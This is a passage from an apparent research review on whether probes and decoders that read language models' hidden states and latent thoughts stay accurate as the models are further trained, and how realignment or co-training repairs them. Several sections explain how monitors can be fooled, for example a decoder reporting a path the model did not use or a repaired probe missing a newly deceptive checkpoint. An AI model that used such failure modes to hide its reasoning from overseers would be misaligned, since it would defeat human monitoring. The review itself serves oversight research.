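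The results with random vectors support the chess paper's reading, since random vectors remove all the content and do little harm. Zeros could disrupt the model simply because they are unlike any input it has seen. The sample may also be tiny, since every percentage matches a whole number of problems out of 21. With 21 problems, the results for skipping the thoughts and randomizing them would differ by only two problems.

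The logit lens gives some evidence that the first thought has content. On a trigonometry problem, its readings included "inverse", "arc" and "angle". At every latent step, however, the top reading was the marker that ends the block. Yang and colleagues warn against treating these readings as a faithful reconstruction of the reasoning. They computed the latent steps without gradients, so GRPO could change the thoughts only indirectly, through the weights that also produce the written text.

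### Accurate readings of unused thoughts

Suppose a probe could tell from the chess model's thoughts, with 99% accuracy, which piece is under attack. Anyone can already see that from the board, and if replacing the thoughts leaves the move unchanged, the probe's result also doesn't explain why the model chose the move.

An accurate decoder can still be misleading. A ProsQA model's latent thoughts could encode the correct path to the answer while the model gets the answer from a shortcut. On an ordinary puzzle, the decoded path and the answer would agree, so a monitor would conclude that the model had used that path to reach the answer. Only an edited puzzle would expose the mistake. Refitting the decoder wouldn't help, because its readings were already correct.

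Unused latent thoughts could still be useful for monitoring a model. For example, if a certain pattern in them tends to accompany deceptive answers, a probe can flag likely deception even if the pattern doesn't cause it. But the correlation may not survive more training, since training can change the pattern without changing the model's behaviour.

It is hard to show that latent thoughts are unused, given the redundant copies that Liang and Pan found and the graded influence that Aswal and colleagues describe. So at every checkpoint, it makes sense to report a decoder's accuracy together with the effect of changing the thoughts it reads.

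### "Yeah" and "No" in one thought

Soft tokens are easier to inspect than Coconut's thoughts because the weights of the words in each mixture are known. *SofT-GRPO* shows how a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning reasons through a GSM8K problem. The two main words in its 288th soft token are "No" and "Yeah". The researchers searched the original model's outputs on all 1,319 test problems and did not find this mixture, so they think it very likely emerged in training.

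They interpret the mixture as a sign that the model is keeping several lines of reasoning open, and suggest that it may also represent a concept more abstract than any single word. They consider the reasoning still interpretable because the most heavily weighted words form readable text, beginning "Okay, so I need to".

Both observations could be right, but a single example is weak evidence of how the code changed. The new element, a mixture of "No" and "Yeah", may have no new meaning and only reflect that the model gives the two words about equal probability of beginning the next sentence. In this method, two equally likely words each get more than 10% of their combined weight about 11% of the time, purely because their random noise happens to be similar.

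Reading only the top word would miss the mixture, and reading both words would not settle what it means. One could replace the mixture with "No" alone, then with "Yeah" alone, and compare the model's continuations. A continuation that appeared with the mixture but with neither word alone would be better evidence of a new code.

Such mixtures may also persist as training continues. In a 7-billion-parameter model, ordinary GRPO reduced the entropy of the word probabilities, a measure of how widely they are spread, to nearly zero. With *SofT-GRPO*, the entropy held steady or rose. SofT-GRPO therefore doesn't push the model towards thoughts that are close to a single word, which would be the easiest to read.

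### No direct test of a frozen decoder

No published study appears to have fitted a decoder to latent thoughts, frozen it, and tested it throughout a run of outcome reinforcement learning. The central claim, that such training makes existing decoders of latent thoughts less accurate, has therefore not been tested directly.

Özeren and Assenmacher's frozen value head comes closest, but they trained the model to raise the head's score, which outcome training does not do.

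For ordinary hidden states, *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) applies one fixed sparse autoencoder to every checkpoint of a reinforcement learning run. It defines the drift of a feature f as the change in its average activation between the first checkpoint and the last:

Δf = āf(T) − āf(0)

A positive value could mean that the model uses the concept more, or that its code for something else has shifted towards that feature. We can't tell which from the average activation alone. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probe accuracy fell to near chance within 1,500 steps of continued training, and realignment restored it. But that study didn't test latent thoughts under outcome reinforcement learning either.

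A direct test would start with a model whose answers depend on its latent thoughts, such as one trained on open-ended word problems. The experimenters would fit a probe for intermediate values just before reinforcement learning and then freeze it. At each later checkpoint, they would compare the frozen probe with a newly fitted one on the same problems, and swap thoughts between problems to check whether the model's answers still depend on them. A supervised training run that changes the weights by a similar amount would help show whether outcome rewards cause more drift than other kinds of training.

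## Decoders fitted to an earlier checkpoint: how they fail and how they are repaired

The best measurements of old decoders on updated models all concern ordinary hidden states rather than latent thoughts. Most of the decoders are linear probes, and most of the updates are quantization or supervised fine-tuning, with little outcome reinforcement learning. These results are still the best available guide to how a decoder fails when it isn't updated along with its model.

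### Which updates break a probe

Duan ran the largest of these tests in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026). Duan fitted linear probes to two instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then froze the probes and applied them to updated versions of each model. Each probe used the hidden state at the last token of a prompt to detect a harmful request, personal information, high stakes, or the difference between an unsafe request and a safe one that sounds similar, which Duan calls refusal-compliance. With six layers, twelve updates and five probes per combination, this gave 2,520 test cells, excluding some quantized versions of Gemma that were not publicly available.

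Five of the updates were forms of quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to reduce the resources needed to run it. The other seven used fine-tuning with low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra weights. Duan trained these to follow general instructions, behave safely, or rewrite text without personal information.

The table shows how the frozen probes performed. AUC is another name for AUROC. A large drop is a loss of at least 0.05, and Duan counts a probe as unusable if its AUC falls below 0.70.

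| Update | Test cells | Median change in AUC | Large drops | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 8-bit or 4-bit quantization | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights only | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| Adapter | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Adapter merged into the weights | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
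| Adapter on a quantized model | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Merging an adapter into the model's weights made almost no difference to which probes failed, so the damage comes from the change in the weights, not from how the developer runs the model. Probes did worst on a quantized model with an adapter, although quantization alone was nearly harmless. The comparison is a little uneven because the last row covers only the safety adapter, while the two rows above it average over all three adapters.

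Duan's explanation is that quantization methods are designed to preserve the model's outputs and in practice also preserve its hidden states, whereas fine-tuning is not designed to preserve outputs.

The share of test cells with a large drop also varied widely among the four kinds of probe. It was 57.1% for personal information, 35.9% for harmful requests, 21.0% for high stakes and 7.9% for refusal-compliance. These figures include the quantized models. After fine-tuning alone, more than 80% of the personal-information cells had a large drop. Duan suggests that personal information is a fine-grained feature that training displaces easily. Two of the seven fine-tuning updates also directly retrained how the model handles personal information.

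Part of this spread is due to the AUC scale, which is compressed near the top. A more even measure is the separation between the two classes, meaning the distance between their average scores divided by the spread within each class. If both classes have bell-shaped scores with the same spread, it is

d′ = √2 Φ⁻¹(AUC)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The refusal-compliance probes started from a median AUC of 0.993, and an AUC drop of 0.05 from there removes about 36% of the separation. The personal-information probes started from 0.848, where the same drop removes only 19%. Measured this way, the median losses were roughly 8% for refusal-compliance and 31% for personal information. The order is the same, but the gap is smaller than the sevenfold difference in large drops suggests.

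AUC can also understate the practical damage. The harmfulness probes lost a median of only 0.024 in AUC, but with the cutoff set to allow 1% false alarms, they typically caught 10 percentage points fewer harmful prompts.

Some of this is predictable before the update. Duan trained a model to rank test cells by their expected loss, using facts such as the layer, the kind of update and how far apart the two classes were in the original model. For families of updates it had not seen, its ranking correlated with the true one at 0.72, compared with 0.58 for the best table of averages. That is accurate enough to decide which probes to recheck first, but not accurate enough to replace rechecking.

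### Probes that kept working

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, found almost no loss after much heavier training. He fitted probes for unsafe requests to four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, then applied them unchanged to each model's instruction-tuned version and to a version trained on 800,000 examples prepared with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The AUC changed by −0.011 to +0.027 on prompts from the same test suite and by −0.015 to +0.053 on a separate set of prompts.

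The hidden states had moved, though. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. In the models trained on DeepSeek-R1's examples, directions unrelated to safety, such as the one separating prompts that begin with "How" from the rest, had rotated by similar amounts.

A 35-degree rotation weakens a probe surprisingly little. If the two classes form round clouds of equal size, a rotation by θ leaves the probe with a fraction cos θ of its original separation between them. At 35 degrees that is 82%, which would lower an AUC of 0.92 to about 0.875, slightly less than what Duan defines as a large drop. Lowering the AUC to 0.70 would take a rotation of about 68 degrees.

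On the models trained with DeepSeek-R1's examples, Tsatsos's probes kept 88% to 98% of the available separation, more than the 82% to 86% expected from the angles. Part of the rotation was probably at right angles to the probes' weights, where movement doesn't affect a linear probe's score.

In a preliminary run, Tsatsos also tried checkpoints trained from the base models by reinforcement learning alone. Their hidden states had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with those of the base models, and the old probe's AUC changed by at most 0.002. Tsatsos points out that models that have barely changed can't be used to test whether a probe still works after a model changes. Still, the run shows that reinforcement learning can leave hidden states almost unchanged, at least while the model is reading a prompt.

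Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, trained probes to predict from a model's hidden states whether it will answer a question correctly. They fitted the probes 200,000 steps into the training of OLMo3-7B and tested them again at the last checkpoint, after most of the pretraining run had passed. The AUC of one design, a small non-linear network that reads the hidden states of every layer, fell only from 0.764 to 0.751. Another design, which adds a low-rank adapter to the model itself, fell from 0.674 to 0.568, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the adapter's dependence on weights that had since changed.

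The durable probe may mostly detect which questions are hard, and hard questions tend to stay hard for every checkpoint. When Liu and colleagues added noise to a checkpoint's weights, the checkpoint's average score fell from 0.50 to 0.29, but the probe's prediction fell only from 0.52 to 0.46. The probe's AUC barely fell because it still ranked the questions well. The probe's durability is therefore weak evidence that the model's internal code stayed the same.

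### Where the probe reads

In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared probes at different positions in the prompt. The probes distinguished German texts written by people from texts written by AI. Laubrock used six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions, fitting each probe on one version of a model and testing it on the other.

At positions within the text, the average loss in d′ was at most 0.15 at any depth. At the last position of the prompt, where the model forms its answer, the average loss grew with depth, reaching 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the layers. For comparison, a fall in d′ from 2 to 1 lowers the AUC from 0.92 to 0.76. Many of the text-position probes were nearly perfect on the longer texts, which could hide a loss, but on short chat messages, where they were less accurate, the largest loss was only 0.16.

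This may explain why Duan and Tsatsos got different results. Duan's probes read the last token of a prompt in chat format, just before the model answers. Tsatsos averaged the hidden states over the last eight tokens of a prompt without chat format. The amount of training can't explain the difference, since Duan's small adapters damaged probes more than 800,000 examples of written reasoning damaged Tsatsos's. A small check by Duan is also consistent with an effect of position. In 12 test cells, probes that read the model's response lost 0.082 in AUC, while probes that read the prompt lost 0.030.

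The evidence on depth is less consistent. Laubrock's answer-position probes had their largest losses in the upper layers. Duan found losses at most depths, and the worst were around the middle layers, for adapters on quantized models.

### When all the scores shift together

AUC measures only whether a probe ranks examples correctly. A monitor also needs a cutoff above which it raises an alarm, and a uniform shift in the hidden states can make the cutoff useless without changing the ranking.

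*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) trained two models to lower the scores of a frozen harmfulness probe, a kind of pressure that outcome rewards alone don't create. Scores for harmful and harmless responses fell together, until the average harmful response was on the harmless side of the cutoff. Newly fitted linear probes could still separate the two groups, with an AUC of 0.88 on one model and 0.90 on the other, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before the training.

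Tsatsos also found a milder shift that the training was not meant to produce. At their default cutoff, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but alarming-sounding prompts in the base models. In the models trained on DeepSeek-R1's examples, the same probes flagged 38% to 68%. A developer who checked only the AUC would have missed this increase in false positives.

Laubrock's figures exclude this kind of failure because Laubrock standardized each version's hidden states using that version's own averages before applying a probe, which removes any uniform shift. The losses at the answer position therefore come from a change of direction or a loss of content.

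The same trick is a cheap repair. If h̄ is the average hidden state of the old checkpoint on some set of inputs and h̄′ that of the new one, then the old decoder can read

h′ − h̄′ + h̄

instead of h′. This needs no labels, only a similar mix of inputs for both averages. It can't undo a rotation.

### Mapping the new vectors back to the old ones

Realignment corrects both. A developer runs the old and new checkpoints on the same inputs and records the hidden states at the same layer and position. For input i, call the old checkpoint's vector hᵢ and the new one's h′ᵢ. The next step is to find the matrix A and vector b that minimize

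Σᵢ ‖A h′ᵢ + b − hᵢ‖²

From then on, the old decoder reads A h′ + b instead of h′. If training has rotated every vector by 60 degrees, as in the earlier example with "add" and "multiply", A rotates them back. The vector b corrects any uniform shift.

The procedure needs no labels, but it needs the old checkpoint or a stored set of its hidden states. For vectors with d numbers, each row of the fit has d + 1 unknowns and each input supplies one equation for that row. The fit therefore needs at least d + 1 inputs, which is 257 at a width of 256 and 4,097 at a width of 4,096. In practice, it needs several times as many to avoid fitting noise.

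For a linear probe, realignment is equivalent to fitting a new probe by least squares to reproduce the old probe's scores on the old checkpoint. Those scores are the labels, so the repaired probe inherits the old probe's mistakes. Fitting the whole map has the advantage that the same map works for every decoder at that layer, including a verbalizer that would take a lot of compute to retrain.

Duan tested this on a separate grid of 216 cells. In 105 of them, the old probe had not deteriorated enough to need repair, and realignment repaired the other 111. Duan counted a probe as repaired if it regained half of its lost AUC or rose back above 0.70, which is a fairly lenient standard, but typical results were much better. The personal-information probes returned to between 0.853 and 0.861 (originally 0.855), and the harmfulness probes to between 0.954 and 0.958 (originally 0.951).

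Duan also fitted maps to shuffled pairs, in which the two vectors came from different inputs. The probes performed worse with these maps or with random rotations than with no repair.

The drift was more extreme in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, where probes fell to near chance within 1,500 training steps in all three runs. The models had eight layers and were trained from scratch on made-up stories. A map fitted to about 7,000 pairs restored the probes' full accuracy. This method also worked between models trained from different random starting points, in all six cases.

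The paper then restricted the map to see what kind of change had occurred. Maps of rank 1 or 4, which can alter only a few directions, recovered almost nothing. A pure rotation recovered about half of the loss. Recovering nearly all of it required a non-rotational change of rank 16 to 64, so training had also stretched or mixed some directions.

This breakdown is based on three cases, only one of which compares an earlier and a later checkpoint of the same model. McCann's rotation between two checkpoints of Pythia-70m repaired a larger share of the damage. Small models trained from scratch may also change much more in 1,500 steps than a pretrained model does during fine-tuning, which could explain why these probes fell to chance level while most of Duan's remained usable.

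### Telling moved content from lost content

Realignment can recover only what the new vectors still contain. A freshly fitted probe can test this, and the share of the loss that it wins back puts a number on the result:

recovery = (fresh probe − old probe on new checkpoint) / (old probe on old checkpoint − old probe on new checkpoint)

Suppose the old probe had an AUC of 0.95 on the old checkpoint and has 0.80 on the new one. If a fresh probe scores 0.947, the recovery is 0.98 and the content has moved. If the fresh probe scores 0.81, the recovery is 0.07, and the content is either gone or no longer readable by a linear probe. A small non-linear probe can help distinguish the two.

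In 42 of Duan's test cells, the median recovery was 0.981, so almost all of the damage there was movement.

Training can also destroy content. In one experiment, *Train the Model, Not the Reader* pushed a model's hidden states towards a verbalizer's reconstructions of them. The model predicted text as well as before, but fresh probes lost accuracy too, at every strength of the push. The paper also trained Pythia-160M with an extra objective (RECAP) to keep certain words readable, then continued training without it. Within 250 steps, the AUC of fresh probes for those words dropped from about 0.99 to about 0.84, most of the way back to that of a model never trained with the objective.

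A map cannot repair all of the loss Laubrock found at the answer position, because fresh probes in the upper layers also did worse after post-training. This happened in four of the six model families on at least one set of texts, with drops of up to 0.9 in d′.

Even when a fresh probe succeeds, it may be recovering the property directly from the words of the prompt. On Laubrock's short messages, a probe that read only the average of the input embeddings, before any layer had processed them, reached a d′ of 1.48, compared with a median of 1.35 for probes two thirds of the way through the models. For a property like this, high recovery shows little more than that the model still has access to its input. Recovering an intermediate result that the model has to calculate is a better test, and latent thoughts are supposed to contain such results.

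### Latent thoughts may not come in matching pairs

No published study appears to have tried realignment on latent thoughts, so we can only infer from how the models compute whether it would work.

A Coconut-style thought is a last-layer hidden state, so the same formulas apply to it. It arises at a position where the model would otherwise be generating its next word, and Laubrock found the largest losses in the upper layers at that kind of position. If the same pattern holds for latent thoughts, their decoders should go out of date sooner than probes that read the text of a prompt.

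The harder problem is finding matching pairs of latent thoughts. When two checkpoints read the same text, the tenth position holds the same word for both, so it is reasonable to treat the two hidden states as versions of the same content. Latent thoughts at the same position may hold different content. In the earlier crossword and sudoku problem, the old checkpoint's third thought might hold 30, the minutes spent on crosswords. After more training, the model might do the sudoku step first, so that its third thought holds 40, or it might have learned to pack both results into one thought. The fit would still treat the two third thoughts as a pair.

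If the mismatches follow no pattern, the best map mostly returns the average old vector, so the old decoder's readings become vague, which is at least easy to notice.

Systematic mismatches are worse because the map can learn them. Suppose that in every alignment problem the fourth step doubles the result of the third, and that training has moved each step one position earlier. Where the old third thought held 30, the new one holds 60. A linear map between high-dimensional vectors can easily learn to turn the code for 60 into the code for 30, the code for 40 into the code for 20, and so on. The old decoder then reports 30 at the third thought, which looks right because 30 does appear in the solution, but the thought holds 60.

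The repair has the same weakness on ordinary hidden states when a probe is meant to detect something about the model's own behavior, such as deception. Duan's monitors were all for detecting properties of the prompt, which don't change between checkpoints. But the old checkpoint might answer a question honestly and the new one deceptively. The fit would then match the new checkpoint's deceptive state to the old one's honest state, and the repaired probe could miss the deception.

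One way to look for shifted steps is to fit a separate map from each new position to each old position, 36 maps for six thoughts, and see which pairing best predicts unseen examples. The intermediate values in the alignment problems should vary independently, or a map can score well by predicting one step from another.

Fitting new probes avoids the pairing problem. On problems with known intermediate values, experimenters can fit a probe for each value at every latent position and see where the value now appears. This makes refitting safer than realignment for latent thoughts, but it requires labels. It therefore doesn't help with verbalizers, which people want for content that nobody has labelled.

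### Replaying the old checkpoint's thoughts

Another possible remedy is to make both checkpoints process the same thoughts. Experimenters would run the old checkpoint on a question, record its latent thoughts z₁ to z₆, and feed them to the new checkpoint in place of its own. *LanteRn* already replays recorded vectors during reinforcement learning, though for a different reason. With replay, both checkpoints have the same inputs up to every position, much as they would with text.

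Replay fails if the code has moved. In the earlier notation, the new model writes Tz where the old one wrote z, and its reading part has adjusted to match. Given the old z, it computes RT⁻¹z instead of Rz. It misreads the recorded thought, so its later hidden states are poor data for fitting a map.

The experimenters could avoid this problem by starting with the first thought, which depends only on the question and needs no replay. They could estimate T by pairing the two checkpoints' first thoughts over many questions. They would then multiply the recorded first thought by this estimate, feed the result to the new checkpoint, collect the second thought, and improve the estimate as they go. This works only if both checkpoints begin with the same step and each uses the same code at all its positions.

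Researchers could also build maps between checkpoints only a few hundred steps apart, where the code has hardly moved, and chain them together. But errors would build up along the chain. If each map preserved 99% of the separation between two classes, 50 maps in a row would preserve about 61%.

Even a good map might not transfer fully to normal use, because the new checkpoint's own thoughts may include vectors that did not appear in the replays. Training a new probe on those thoughts, for at least a few labelled properties, would show how serious this problem is.

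Replay can also test for drift without a map or a decoder. The new checkpoint answers each question three times, using its own thoughts, the old checkpoint's thoughts for the same question, and the old checkpoint's thoughts for a different question. If accuracy is nearly as high with the old thoughts for the same question as with the model's own, and much lower with those for a different question, the code has mostly stayed in place. If accuracy is low with both sets of old thoughts, the code has probably moved, although the old vectors could also disrupt the model simply because they are unfamiliar. If accuracy is the same in all three cases, the answers don't depend on the thoughts.

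Laubrock did something similar with ordinary hidden states, joining the lower layers of a base model to the upper layers of its fine-tuned version with no map between them. The combined models still produced fluent text, so in those two model families supervised fine-tuning had left the internal code largely compatible with the base model's. The equivalent experiment on a Coconut-style model before and after outcome reinforcement learning would need little more than two saved checkpoints and a set of questions the model needs its latent thoughts to answer.

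## Training the decoder with the model, or tying the code to words

Realignment and refitting happen after the model has changed. Developers can instead train a decoder throughout the model's training, or restrict the latent thoughts so that they stay close to words.

Training the decoder jointly with the model can preserve the reasoning steps in the latent thoughts, because the decoder's loss rises when a step disappears. This works only if gradients from that loss also update the model's own weights. The code itself can still change, since the decoder adapts along with the model.

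### A written step for every thought

SIM-CoT, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2025, adds a decoder to Coconut. The decoder, as *Beyond Imitation* describes it, is a second language model that turns latent thoughts back into the written steps they replaced. If zₖ stands for the thoughts that replace step k, and rₖ for the words of that step, the extra loss is

L_decoder = −Σₖ log p(rₖ | zₖ)

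The gradient runs through the decoder into the thoughts, and then into the weights that produced them. If a step was 3 × 10 = 30 and the thought encodes the 10 but not the 3, training corrects the model as well as the decoder. Anyone who wants only the answer can leave out the decoder after training.

This supervision did not lower accuracy. Wei and colleagues reported that a Llama model with 1 billion parameters averaged 45.8% on four sets of word problems with the supervision, compared with 41.1% for plain Coconut. *Beyond Imitation* repeated the comparison and got 43.6% with the supervision and 41.7% for plain Coconut.

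SIM-CoT made reinforcement learning harder. With Gaussian noise added to the thoughts, GRPO raised plain Coconut from 41.7% to 45.5% but brought SIM-CoT no stable benefit. *Beyond Imitation* attributes this to the decoder's supervision, which seems to leave each thought little room to vary. Training with Coconut first and SIM-CoT second partly solved the problem, and GRPO then raised the average from 46.0% to 47.1%. A code with little room to vary might also drift more slowly, but these experiments did not measure drift.

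### Models that decode their own thoughts

In SELR (Self-Explainable Latent Reasoning), one model both reasons in latent thoughts and decodes them into text. Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Think in Latent, Explain in Language*, trained it with two equally weighted losses. The first trains the model to read a question, produce latent thoughts and give the right answer. The second trains it to write out the reference solution when given those thoughts and an instruction to decode them. Gradients from both losses update the same parameters.

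The model decodes without the question in its input, so it can't solve the problem again from the text. It might still solve it from the thoughts, if they contain the question's numbers.

With a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and six latent thoughts, SELR solved 42.5% of GSM8K problems. A retrained Coconut solved 30.8%, and the same model reasoning in words solved 64.1%. The decoding loss accounts for only part of the gain over Coconut. In a simpler version with one training stage, accuracy was 35.0% with that loss and 34.0% without it.

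Zhao and colleagues tested readability on a 3-billion-parameter vision model whose three thoughts stand for a summary of the task, a caption of the image and the reasoning. They compared SELR with Heima, an earlier method that trains a separate, larger decoder for each thought. SELR's decoded summaries had a BLEU score of 19.0 against Heima's 15.9, and its captions scored 18.3 against 12.8. For the reasoning, which matters most to a monitor, the scores were nearly equal, at 11.4 for SELR and 11.2 for Heima.

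BLEU measures only how close the decoded text is to a reference solution, so Zhao and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to rate, from 0 to 1, how well the text agreed with the model's answer. The best version averaged 0.53 when the answer was right and 0.24 when it was wrong. They interpret the gap as a sign that the text reflects the real reasoning. But a decoder that always wrote the textbook solution, whatever the model had done, would produce the same gap, because that solution agrees with the model's answer only when the answer is right. A better test would be to change the thoughts and check whether the text and the answer change together.

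### Rewarding coherent readings

ATP-Latent, the method that *Beyond Imitation* proposes, starts much like SIM-CoT, with two latent thoughts per written step and a decoder whose loss reaches the model. The model also predicts how much each thought may vary and draws the thought at random from that range, which gives reinforcement learning something to compare. In the reinforcement learning stage, the decoder's output becomes part of the reward:

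reward = (1 + 0.1 C) · correct + 0.5 · format

Here "correct" and "format" are 1 or 0, and C is the coherence of the decoded steps, which is the share of equations whose result appears in a later equation or in the final answer. Suppose the decoded steps for the crossword and sudoku problem are 3 × 10 = 30, 8 × 5 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. All three results appear again, so C is 1. If the second equation were 8 × 5 = 45, its result would not appear again, and C would be 2/3.

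Reinforcement learning raised average accuracy on the four sets of word problems from 45.8% to 47.7%. Reasoning in words reached 54.3% but used about three times as many tokens. Rewarding only coherence and format, not right answers, still raised accuracy to 46.7%. This is plausible because right answers already had more coherent readings than wrong ones before reinforcement learning.

GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so even a bonus of at most 10% could distort the code. Suppose all four attempts at a question are right and only one has a coherent reading. Their rewards are 1.1, 1, 1 and 1, leaving out the format reward, which is the same for all. The coherent attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58, the same as if it had been the only right answer. On questions that the model always solves, the update therefore depends only on coherence.

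Decoded steps can also easily be coherent without being accurate. If the decoder translated the same thoughts into the single equation 60 + 10 = 70, C would be 1 again, although nothing in the problem takes 60 minutes. *Beyond Imitation* shows examples whose decoded steps became more consistent during training, but the reward would have that effect whether or not the model followed those steps.

The reinforcement learning objective contains no decoder loss, so the decoder apparently stays fixed after the supervised stage while the model keeps changing. The reward discourages drift that makes the readings inconsistent, but not drift from one consistent set of equations to another.

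### Mixing words into the thought

*Latent Thoughts Tuning* has no decoder. It ties the thoughts to words by mixing the hidden state h with a soft token:

z = α h + (1 − α) Σ p(w) e(w)

The soft token lies in the convex hull of the embeddings, so z is at most α times as far from the hull as h is. When α is 0.5, the fusion at least halves the distance. The training targets are ordinary words that follow the thoughts.

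In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the fusion raised average accuracy on four sets of word problems to 68.8%, compared with 45.3% for raw hidden states and 61.7% for reasoning in words. The fused model still writes its solution in words and adds latent thoughts only where its next-token prediction is uncertain, so it doesn't reduce the amount of text the way Coconut does.

The paper's experiments test accuracy and whether thoughts for different problems stay distinct, but not whether people can read them. Someone who knows α and the probabilities can compute the word part exactly, but subtracting it leaves αh, which can drift as freely as a thought in Coconut. The limit on z's distance from the hull is also relative to h's distance, so if further training moves h twice as far from the hull, z may move twice as far too.

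Using the soft token without h loses any information in h that the next-word probabilities don't express. In the same tests, the soft token alone scored 66.0% with the 8-billion-parameter model, close to the fused version. With a 3-billion-parameter model, it scored 44.5%, against 52.4% for fusion. Part of that gap may be due to training, because the soft-token method had no further training.

### A vocabulary of latent tokens

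A stricter way to limit drift is to allow only a fixed list of thoughts. Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?*, built such a list, called a codebook, for a method they named Discrete Latent Reasoning (DLR). They rendered about a million written solutions as images, compressed the images into vectors with a vision encoder, and replaced each vector by the nearest of 10,000 codebook entries:

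index = the k that minimizes ‖h + noise − cₖ‖

A decoder learned to recover the written solution from the entries alone. The 10,000 entries then became extra tokens in the language model's vocabulary, and the model generates them one at a time, as it does words. Each latent step therefore has a probability, so both GRPO and the penalty for departing from a reference model apply to it directly.

Each latent token is one choice among 10,000 codebook entries, so it carries at most 13.3 bits. The model used about 6.5 latent tokens per GSM8K problem, so a typical chain holds less than 90 bits, far less than a handful of continuous vectors could hold. Codebooks with 20,000 or 40,000 entries did no better.

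A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters solved 63.3% of GSM8K problems this way, compared with 16.1% for Coconut and 81.2% for written reasoning, which took 127 tokens on average. On the harder MATH-500, it scored 44.6%, compared with 55.8% for written reasoning.

During supervised training, the decoder learns to translate the latent tokens, but a stop-gradient (an operation that blocks the backward pass) prevents its loss from updating the language model. For reinforcement learning, Chang and colleagues freeze the decoder and the codebook and add a reward for the decoded text. A separate frozen model answers the question after reading the decoded text, and a correct answer adds 0.25 to the attempt's reward. This raised accuracy on GSM8K from 59.6% to 63.3%.

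The reward is a fairly weak check on the decoded text, because the evaluating model is also given the question. On an easy problem, it can reach the right answer even when the decoded steps are poor.

Some of the published readings are poor. In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the decoded text gives the right number, 540, but in miles. In another, a lemon tree costs $90 to plant and bears 2,256,855 lemons a year, which sell for $1.50 each, and the question is when it turns a profit. The decoded text multiplies 90 by 1.5 to get 135, while the model correctly answers one year. Chang and colleagues regard such slips as noise around sound logic, which is fair for the error in units. But the lemon calculation doesn't lead to the model's answer, so either the decoder misread the tokens or the model found the answer another way.

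A codebook also fixes only which symbols exist, so further training can still change what the model uses a symbol for. Lee and colleagues' translation agents similarly came to use "punk" for "child".

### RECAP: linear heads on external targets

The most thorough test of training a model to stay readable concerns ordinary hidden states. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* proposes RECAP (Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors), which attaches linear heads, in effect probes, to one layer and trains them together with the model:

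loss = language-modelling loss + w · head loss

The heads are trained to predict facts about the text that a program can compute, such as which place a story has mentioned or whether each of 64 chosen words occurred in the last stretch of text. The gradient from the heads also updates the model. The experimenters measured readability with newly trained probes rather than the heads, because a model and its heads might adapt to each other in a way that no other decoder could use.

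In small models trained from scratch on made-up stories, fresh probes read every chosen fact perfectly in all five runs, and the language-modelling loss rose by only 0.001 nats. The heads could not read facts that the story had not yet mentioned, which suggests they read real content.

The penalty was larger in Pythia-160M, a pretrained model, and depended on the design. "Balanced" means that the loss gives the rare cases where a word is present as much weight as the common cases where it is absent.

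| Chosen words | Weight w | Extra language-modelling loss (nats) | AUC of fresh probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.77–0.80 |
| 8 | 1.0 | 0.047 | 1.00 |
| 64 | 1.0 | 0.064 | 0.95–0.97 |
| 64, balanced | 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.97–0.99 |
| 512, balanced | 1.0 | 0.14–0.20 | 0.97–0.99 |

An extra 0.010 nats makes the model's perplexity, a standard measure of how badly it predicts text, about 1% worse. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.015 to +0.034, so the true increase could be zero. An extra 0.14 to 0.20 nats makes perplexity 15% to 22% worse, which is a serious loss of quality for a language model. The run with 512 words also weighted the heads ten times as heavily, so the number of words doesn't account for the whole difference. Still, 512 separate facts have to fit into a hidden state with 768 dimensions.

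Without balancing, the heads for 512 words reached a low loss by predicting "absent" nearly every time. The training curve looked fine, but newly trained probes recovered no additional information.

Most of this readability faded within 250 steps of removing the heads. After 2,000 steps, fresh probes had an AUC of 0.79 to 0.81, barely higher than for a model that never had heads. The same happened on new text from the original source, so a change of data was not the cause. Applying the head loss at every tenth step kept the AUC between 0.85 and 0.90. A developer who uses RECAP in pretraining and then drops the heads for reinforcement learning could lose most of the benefit early in the run.

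RECAP covers only facts chosen in advance, and Pythia's hidden states became no more readable for words outside the list. For words on the list, the method also helps to check a verbalizer. Of the words named by a verbalizer trained on the RECAP model, 44% had occurred in the text, compared with 6% for one trained on the ordinary model. A probe ranked the verbalizer's true claims above its false ones with an AUC of 0.965, compared with 0.823 without RECAP. When an adversary replaced true words with false ones, choosing the replacements that least reduced the verbalizer's reconstruction score, the probe's AUC was still 0.952 with RECAP but fell to chance on the ordinary model.

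Applying RECAP to latent thoughts would require a target for what each thought should hold, such as the number 30. These targets are known only for problems with worked solutions, so the result would be close to SIM-CoT with a simpler decoder.

### When the decoder shapes what it reads

The main objection to these methods is that a decoder that influences the model may get agreeable rather than faithful output. How serious this is depends on how the decoder influences the model. The table also gives each method's percent accuracy on GSM8K, alongside the accuracy of the same model trained to reason in words.

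| Method | Decoder's influence on the model | Model | Latent | In words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLR, supervised stage | None | Qwen, 4 billion | 48.0 | 81.2 |
| SIM-CoT, repeated | Its loss | Llama, 1 billion | 35.9 | 52.3 |
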